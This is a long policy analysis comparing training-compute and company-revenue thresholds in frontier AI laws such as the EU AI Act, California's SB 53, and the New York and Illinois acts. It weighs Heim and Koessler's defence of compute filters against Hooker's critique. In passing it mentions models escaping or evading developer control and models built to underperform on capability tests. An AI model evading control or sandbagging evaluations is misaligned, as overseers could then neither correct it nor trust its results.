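# Compute thresholds and revenue thresholds: which better tracks the risk of advanced AI

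## How laws use compute and revenue to decide who is covered

Governments have begun to pass laws on the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Legislators worry that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human direction, or escape its developer's control. They also want to leave most of the AI industry alone, so each law needs a rule to pick out the few models and companies it covers. The laws mainly use two kinds of threshold, above which legal duties apply. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A revenue threshold is an amount of annual company revenue. The European Union relies mainly on compute, while California, New York and Illinois use both.

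The risk of severe harm from an AI model depends on what the model can do, who can use it and what safeguards surround it. Nobody knows much about that risk until testers have spent time with the finished model, but a company needs to know before then, sometimes before training starts, whether it has legal duties. Lawmakers therefore use compute or revenue as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the risk.

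A proxy is overinclusive when it covers cases that pose little risk, and underinclusive when it misses cases that pose serious risk. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls the first error a "compliance tax" because developers of harmless models pay for audits, reports and risk frameworks that protect nobody. Moving a single threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If the law adds a second test and applies duties only to companies that meet both, it burdens fewer harmless developers, but a dangerous one can escape by failing either test.

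Compute and revenue also measure different things. Legislators use the compute spent training a model to guess whether it could be dangerous. A company's revenue reveals little about what its models can do, but it is a fair guide to whether the company can afford lawyers, safety staff and auditors. California's legislature addressed both concerns in the findings that open its 2025 law, SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature called for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

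### Counting training compute

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part. The legal thresholds count total operations, but chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, and the two are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of frontier AI laws from the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly describes the thresholds as operations per second.

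One way to work out the total is from the hardware. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in most American rules, would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 chips running for ten weeks. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the same total would take about 1.3 million chip-weeks.

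The other method needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 x parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The six comes from counting the operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would need about 3 x 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold and under the American one. Developers choose both quantities in advance, so they can estimate the total before training starts, which is one reason researchers favoured compute as a first test.

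### From the 2023 executive order to SB 1047

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold. Developers of models above it had to report to the federal government on their training runs and safety tests. The Center for Data Innovation notes that no model on the market exceeded the threshold at the time; xAI's Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the order. Most state bills still use the threshold, although the Center finds no strong technical basis for it.

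The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. But a developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The European AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, CSIS notes. The Act therefore allows officials to correct for both harmless models above the threshold and dangerous models below it. Both corrections require officials to judge a model's capabilities, which the threshold lets them avoid in ordinary cases.

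A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers many more models than one of 10^26. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in the public estimates of the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These counts exclude models for which Epoch had no estimate.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined the federal compute threshold with a cost threshold. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million worth of computing to train, with lower thresholds for fine-tuned versions of existing models. The cost threshold would have narrowed the bill's coverage by an amount that depended on the market for chips. In the A100 example, training at full speed takes 530,000 chip-weeks, or about 89 million chip-hours, which would cost $100 million if each chip rented for about $1.12 an hour. At any lower rent, a model could pass 10^26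 FLOP and still fall outside the bill.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, have safety protocols in place before training began, and undergo a yearly independent audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models and warning that smaller, specialized ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". His objection was that the bill covered too few models, while much of the industry's opposition concerned the burden on the companies it did cover.

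### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on September 29, 2025. Under SB 1047, a model had to pass both a compute test and a price test before any duty applied. SB 53 replaced the price test with company revenue, but it uses compute alone to decide which developers are covered. Revenue determines how much a covered developer has to do.

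The statute defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to train one, so the duties can begin before the model exists. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

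Under that last definition, the revenue need not come from AI, so a small laboratory controlled by a large retailer or carmaker counts as large. The test uses the previous year's revenue, so a company whose sales first pass $500 million in 2026 moves up a tier in 2027. A laboratory with large investment but little or no income from sales stays in the lower tier however powerful its models are.

Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

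| Under SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
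| Allow safety staff to report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' part in them, to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | No | Yes |
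| Run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Published summaries often confuse the law's tiers. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers above the revenue threshold, which omits the lower tier. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* applies the requirement for risk-assessment summaries to every frontier developer, but the statute applies it only to large ones.

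The last row of the table matters most for comparing the two proxies. A developer below the revenue line has to publish basic facts and report incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to it. SB 53 therefore uses compute to decide which developers it covers and revenue to decide nearly everything else about how it treats them.

Legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. As a result, no California official can bring a dangerous model under the rules if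 it falls below the threshold, as the European AI Office can.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to change the definitions. Under the statute, the compute-based definition of a frontier model should capture models at the frontier of AI development, and the revenue-based definition of a large frontier developer should capture "well-resourced" developers. The department must also weigh how early a company can tell that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, still lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions ahead of California.

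### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue test. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that this version applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training such models. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments. In March 2026, these amendments replaced the spending test and the distillation clause with California's two tiers.

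The thresholds in the two states now match, but the laws still differ in some details. RAISE applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities doing academic research. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state. Gluck notes that New York gave its regulators rulemaking power, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature.

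Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, uses the same two thresholds but attaches a more expensive duty to the upper one. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the framework rules, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). No other state requires this. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory disclosure as a starting point because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. When a law mostly requires disclosure, covering a harmless developer by mistake costs fairly little. A yearly audit raises that cost, but Illinois requires it only of companies that can presumably afford it.

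California's law took effect on January 1, 2026, and is the only one of the three in force as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. New York opened its registration portal on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026), and a week later the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act. A December 2025 federal executive order threatens to withhold money from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The order has led some states to retreat, but it did not stop these three (Dunne, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

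Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation cites these figures as evidence that the compute threshold will soon cover far more models than its drafters intended. Under the state laws, a company that newly crosses the threshold but has modest revenue would fall into the lower tier, which requires short reports and incident notices. Congress may adopt the same design, since the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, also uses California's definition.

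## The case for training compute as a first filter

Governments adopted compute thresholds before researchers had written much in their defence. Heim and Koessler (2024) gave the fullest defence in *Training Compute Thresholds*, written while the federal executive order was still in force. They accept that training compute is a poor measure of risk, but argue that regulators have no better way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They call this use an initial filter, meaning an inexpensive first test that selects models for examination but does not determine what safeguards they need.

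### From compute to risk

The argument starts with scaling laws, the finding that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how wrong those predictions are. Models with lower loss tend to do better at real tasks such as coding or answering questions. A more capable model can do more harm, because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its developer never intended. People also use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure affects more people.

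Each of these links is loose. The link between compute and loss holds for deep learning as developers have practised it so far, but a new way of building models could break it. The link between loss and capability has exceptions. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. On other tasks, an ability seems to appear suddenly, partly because tests mark answers only as right or wrong, which hides gradual improvement.

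How much risk a capable model poses also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to cause harm, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well institutions cope with an attack. Heim and Koessler concede that greater capability may reduce some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, and that nobody has the data to tell whether this reduction is larger than the increase in other risks.

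The correlation between compute and risk weakens with each link in the chain. Suppose each link had a correlation of 0.8, which is strong, and compute affected risk only through these links. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 x 0.8 x 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler put no numbers on the links, but the arithmetic helps explain why they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" while defending its use. They expected the relationship to weaken gradually, if at all. Critics such as the AI researcher Sara Hooker think it is already too weak to base regulation on.

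### Five practical advantages

Tracking risk is the first of six features that Heim and Koessler claim for training compute. The other five are practical.

Training compute is easy to measure, and the result is a single number. There is no official method for measuring it, but Heim and Koessler think small errors matter little when the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. They would count only pre-training, the first large run on general data.

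With the same methods, a company that cuts its training compute ends up with a weaker model, so it can avoid a compute threshold only by giving up some of the capability that worries regulators. Test scores are easier to manipulate than training compute, because a developer can choose which tests to run or build a model that underperforms on them.

Developers know how much compute a model will use before training starts, so a regulator can require protection against theft before there is a finished model to steal. A cloud company that rents out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

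Finally, training compute tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they considered optimistic. These figures exclude staff and all computing beyond pre-training. At those prices, SB 1047's $100 million cost test would have exempted models up to about 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP. A compute threshold used this way is meant to spare small companies, which is also the main purpose of a revenue threshold, but it does so only indirectly, because even in 2024 a well-funded startup could have found $7 million.

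### Why a better proxy can be a worse filter

Heim and Koessler rated eleven possible metrics, including the number of parameters, the training data and the model's applications. They describe the ratings as a first pass, and these are judgments, not measurements. Four of the metrics show the pattern:

| | Training compute | Capability evaluations | Number of users | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
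| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | High for some risks, low for others | High |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium | High | Medium |
| Available before development | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Available before deployment | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Verifiable by outsiders | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
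| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium to high |
| Need for frequent updates | Medium | Medium | High | Low |

Capability evaluations and risk estimates both track risk better than compute does. But if a law used either one to decide whom it covered, every developer would have to carry out a difficult assessment just to learn whether the law required one. Suppose developers release 1,000 general-purpose models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000, so that evaluating them all would cost $500 million. If a compute threshold first reduced the number to 30, the evaluations would cost $15 million, and the developers of the other 970 models would only have to do a short calculation.

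That saving is worthwhile only if the filter rarely misses a dangerous model. An evaluation can clear a harmless model that crossed the threshold, but a dangerous one that stayed below it might never be examined. It therefore makes sense to set a first filter somewhat low, as long as crossing it places little burden on developers.

An AI developer has no reliable count of a model's users until after release, and a low count would not rule out a catastrophe, because a single thief or terrorist with access to the model might be enough to cause one. User counts are more useful for online platforms, whose potential for harm grows with their audience. The EU's Digital Services Act uses them to pick out very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

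The eleven metrics do not include company revenue, which American states have paired with compute. The comparison supports compute over other ways of judging a model, but it does not test compute against revenue.

### What the filter should and should not decide

Heim and Koessler argue that the burden of a duty should match the quality of the metric that triggers it. Because compute is a crude metric, crossing a compute threshold should trigger inexpensive or reversible duties: notifying the government, testing the model and assessing its risks. The results should then determine which lasting safeguards the developer needs. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as protecting the model from theft during training, provided the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. They also advise a higher threshold for stricter requirements.

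Regulators in other fields also use first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency studies a contaminant's ecological risk in depth only if its concentration exceeds a set level. LawAI, a legal research organization, took a similar view of AI in comments to California's working group on frontier models, calling compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a promising complement.

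The EU AI Act fits this pattern fairly well, since a developer can use its evaluations to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 fits less well, because a developer with a powerful model and modest sales can cross the compute threshold without having to do the closer examination the filter is supposed to trigger.

Heim and Koessler also want most AI rules to apply regardless of compute. A small model used in hiring can discriminate as easily as a large one, and privacy and copyright problems arise with models of any size. They are unsure whether compute thresholds suit specialized biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do and may depend more on the quality of their data.

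### The trouble with updating the number

Any fixed threshold goes out of date, and some of the changes that outdate it give reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Suppose a new training method halves the compute needed for a dangerous capability, from 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP to 6 x 10^25. An equally dangerous model would then fall below a threshold of 10^26, and the regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models.

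The new method also halves the cost of building the model, so more startups and university groups can afford to build it. A lower threshold would cover them too. Heim and Koessler treat this growing burden on small developers as a possible reason to raise the threshold instead. However, better algorithms do not by themselves make 10^26 operations cheaper, so they mainly bring in small developers when legislators lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities. Legislators then have to choose between accepting more risk and regulating more companies, a choice that technical findings cannot settle.

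With cheaper chips, more companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. The chips do not change what such a model can do, so a model at the threshold is no riskier than before. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations AI chips deliver per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million training run of mid-2024 would cost a little over $3 million by the end of 2026. A regulator could raise the threshold to exempt the new companies, but it would then no longer cover some models as risky as those it used to cover.

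Governments may also have reasons to move the threshold that are unrelated to computing. They chose today's thresholds as a precaution, because they did not know which models were dangerous. They can raise the threshold if testing shows that models of a certain size are safe, or if society gets better at withstanding attacks. More numerous or more skilled attackers would be a reason to lower it.

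Regulators could instead measure "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. If a model is trained with 10^25 FLOP, but an older method would have needed 3 x 10^25 FLOP to reach the same performance, its effective compute is 3 x 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler consider the idea promising but advise regulators against using it for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance test to use, and outsiders might need access to company secrets to check the result.

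Heim and Koessler wanted officials to examine the federal threshold at least every couple of months, more often than California's yearly review.

### How many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It first projects the world's total AI compute, using a growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of an estimate of 3.4-fold annual growth in that total and the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute between 2017 and 2023. The lower figure has three times the weight of the higher one.

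They then assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of training compute. The largest model's share was uncertain, so they let it vary between 5% and 50%.

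| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning warn that the dataset includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. The number of models a law covers could also differ from the number above its threshold. For instance, some Chinese models will never be sold in Europe or America, and companies that modify existing models might acquire duties of their own.

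Later counts are a poor test of the forecast. If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grew at a steady exponential rate from two in April 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028, there would be about six in May 2026. CSIS counted three that month. But it also counted only about eighteen models above 10^25 FLOP, fewer than the thirty counted a year earlier. A running total should not fall, so the two counts must cover different sets of models. Outsiders may be able to verify training compute in principle, as Heim and Koessler argue, but the public figures are too incomplete for a reliable count of models.

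Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a much steadier workload for a regulator. But a model could fall out of coverage because a rival had trained a larger one, even though the smaller model was no less dangerous than before.

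### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

Where to set the threshold became a political dispute in October 2026. On October 16, Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53, and require outside evaluators to examine companies' models. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the levels in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026).

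David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he said that the threshold was about a hundredth of the 10^27 FLOP of leading models and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

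Sacks is right that the significance of 10^25 FLOP has changed. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed models trained on 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP at the frontier. If leading models now take 10^27 FLOP, that range is below the frontier, where Heim and Koessler thought a threshold was most likely to burden harmless models. But a model's distance from the frontier does not measure its danger. With better algorithms, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP in 2026 can probably do more than one trained on the same amount of compute in 2024.

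The warning about startups is less convincing, at least against the proposal behind the bill. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, described the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the bill keeps both conditions, a startup could cross the compute threshold and remain exempt until it had become a very large business.

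The framework imposes expensive duties, including a risk report every six months and regular review by an independent evaluator. Heim and Koessler would advise pairing such duties with a higher compute threshold, but Anthropic limits them by company size instead. Size would mostly determine which companies are covered, because at 2024 prices a 10^25 FLOP training run cost less than 1% of a $1 billion research budget, and almost any AI developer with that budget could easily cross the compute threshold. The compute test would mainly exempt large companies that build their products on other developers' models.

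## Where training compute fails to track capability and risk

Heim and Koessler defend compute as a rough way of choosing which models to examine. Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's research lab in 2024, doubts that it works even for that. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she calls the current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that the essay raises some real difficulties but lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the laws. For example, Hooker treats the numbers as static, but both the 2023 executive order and the EU AI Act required officials to update them.

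### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker's main evidence is that small models keep overtaking large ones. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, the best daily score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outscored Falcon 180B. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

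These comparisons are between numbers of parameters, though, and the laws count operations. A small model can take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. The formula from earlier, 6 x parameters x training tokens, gives these estimates:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 x 10^23 FLOP |
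| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 x 10^23 FLOP |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 x 10^24 FLOP |

Llama 3 8B took almost twice as much compute to train as BLOOM, which has 22 times as many parameters. A recent small model beating BLOOM is therefore weak evidence against compute as a measure of capability. Longer training probably also explains part of the rise in small models' leaderboard scores. Meta trained its first 13-billion-parameter Llama model, released in early 2023, on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 7.8 x 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3 8B is smaller but took nine times as much compute.

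The Falcon comparison does count against compute, because Falcon 180B took five times as many operations to train as Llama 3 8B and still did worse. Hooker attributes such results to cleaner data and better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured both effects by training small models with the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient over the period, or 1.9 times each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in under four years. But their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the American threshold, so progress at the frontier may be faster or slower.

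Heim and Koessler expect such progress to be gradual, which would give regulators time to adjust. However, Falcon 180B came out only seven months before Llama 3 8B. If efficiency improves 1.9-fold a year, seven months of progress would cut the compute needed by about 30%, but Llama used 80% less than Falcon. Differences between developers probably explain much of the remaining gap, and updating a threshold cannot correct for them. All three models were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP, so the comparison does not show a dangerous model escaping a legal threshold.

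### Predicting abilities from scale

Hooker argues that nobody can predict the scale at which a particular dangerous ability will appear. Ideally, a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP would rest on such a prediction. Scaling laws predict a model's loss much more reliably than its performance on particular tasks. Performance at writing code has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but some other abilities have improved erratically. Researchers also have little data, often fewer than 100 data points, because each one is a whole trained model. A developer can use a scaling law to plan its next training run, but a legislature has to look several orders of magnitude ahead, where the forecasts are least reliable.

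Heim and Koessler concede that capabilities can jump, or seem to. They see this as a reason to examine the largest models first, since a model trained on more compute than any before it may have dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw. A compute threshold can be a useful filter even if it doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. This is a good answer to the objection to having any threshold, but it doesn't justify a particular number. Regulators can set the threshold above, at or below the level of the largest existing models, depending mostly on how cautious they want to be.

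### What counts toward the total

Hooker lists several kinds of model for which the laws of 2024 did not explain how to count operations. One is the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's component networks, called experts. Suppose such a model has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Putting all the parameters into the formula gives 1.2 x 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold. Using only the active parameters gives 1.2 x 10^25, which is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, and that number is what the thresholds are supposed to measure. Hooker recommends including the training of every expert, which the lower figure already does because different tokens pass through different experts.

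Compute thresholds are harder to apply when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one company releases a model trained on 9 x 10^25 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 2 x 10^25. SB 53 adds the two together, so the new version crosses the threshold. But the second company did less than a fifth of the training and may have to guess how much compute the first company used.

Hooker also asks how to treat products that combine several models. A company might pass each question through a chain of models, or let AI agents use tools and consult one another. The combination can do more than any of its parts, yet every model in it may be below the threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators need to clarify the distinction between a model and a system.

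They recommend guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, on how to count compute, and are not worried about small errors. But a tenfold disagreement, like the one in the mixture-of-experts example, equals about twenty months of growth at their rate of fourfold a year.

### Equal compute, unequal danger

The amount of compute used also doesn't show whether a model has had safety training. If two developers use the same amount of compute but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, a compute threshold treats the models as equally risky. Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter and leave this difference to later evaluations. Revenue has the same limitation, since two companies with equal sales may put very different amounts of effort into safety. It can make sense for a first test to ignore safety training, though, because someone who steals or downloads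 a model can often train it to stop refusing.

The danger at a given amount of compute also depends on the type of model. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences. The protein model xTrimoPGLM soon exceeded this threshold sixfold, and many other models came within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no clear sign that these models were riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training set. Galactica 120B, a general science model, could work with biological sequences but probably would not have counted as a biological model.

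Heim and Koessler doubt that compute thresholds suit specialized biological tools, but they think thresholds could make sense for language models trained on biological data, such as ESM3, although there is little research on how these models scale. The three state laws have no separate threshold for biology, so none of them covers a protein model trained on 10^24 FLOP, however dangerous it might be.

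A single compute threshold can be too strict for models that serve many languages. These models need extra compute for each language, so one may cross the threshold without being any better at dangerous tasks than a smaller English-only model.

### What reasoning models changed

Hooker warned that developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run without adding much to its compute total. They can give it a search tool, let it read longer documents, or have it attempt a problem several times and pick the best answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

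They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe its effect and recounting after every modification would burden developers. Post-training, the training that follows, also usually added only around 1% to pre-training compute, and the most they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They suggested a safety margin of roughly a factor of ten to allow for future improvements. They did not expect post-training to make a model as capable as those trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

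In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and learns from the ones that earn a reward. On many tasks, o1 does better the longer it reasons, but longer reasoning uses more inference compute, the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts. A training compute threshold doesn't count inference compute. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing laws around pre-training just as major AI companies were turning to other methods.

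Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) gives o1-mini as an example of a model that compute thresholds miss. This much smaller version of o1 outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. The paper also reports industry estimates that post-training had grown to 10–20% of all training compute.

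That growth has only a modest effect on which models cross a threshold. If post-training takes 20% of the total, a model with 8 x 10^25 FLOP of pre-training reaches 10^26 overall. Counting only pre-training would miss the fairly narrow band of models between 8 x 10^25 and 10^26. Even if post-training grew to match pre-training, the total would only double. The bigger problem is that the threshold weights all operations equally, even though an operation used for reinforcement learning may add far more capability than one used for pre-training.

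Including post-training also makes the total harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether developers should count the compute used for generating synthetic data (training material that AI models produce), for training runs that fail and restart from an earlier point, and for experimental methods that turn out not to help. If models keep learning after release, ordinary use might count as training. A model above the threshold might also help discover a more efficient design, which the developer could use to build a powerful successor below the threshold.

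The EU AI Act's recitals include synthetic data generation in the compute total. If American states adopt different counting rules, the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect developers to exploit unclear rules to stay just under a threshold, and regulators to respond with burdensome audits. They prefer laws that cover large developers instead of particular models.

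Figures from 2026 suggest that capability can change greatly with little change in pre-training. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. The advice to count only pre-training is therefore outdated, and SB 53's broader count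 is the better rule, although it still omits inference compute.

### The fall in loss in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, plots the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

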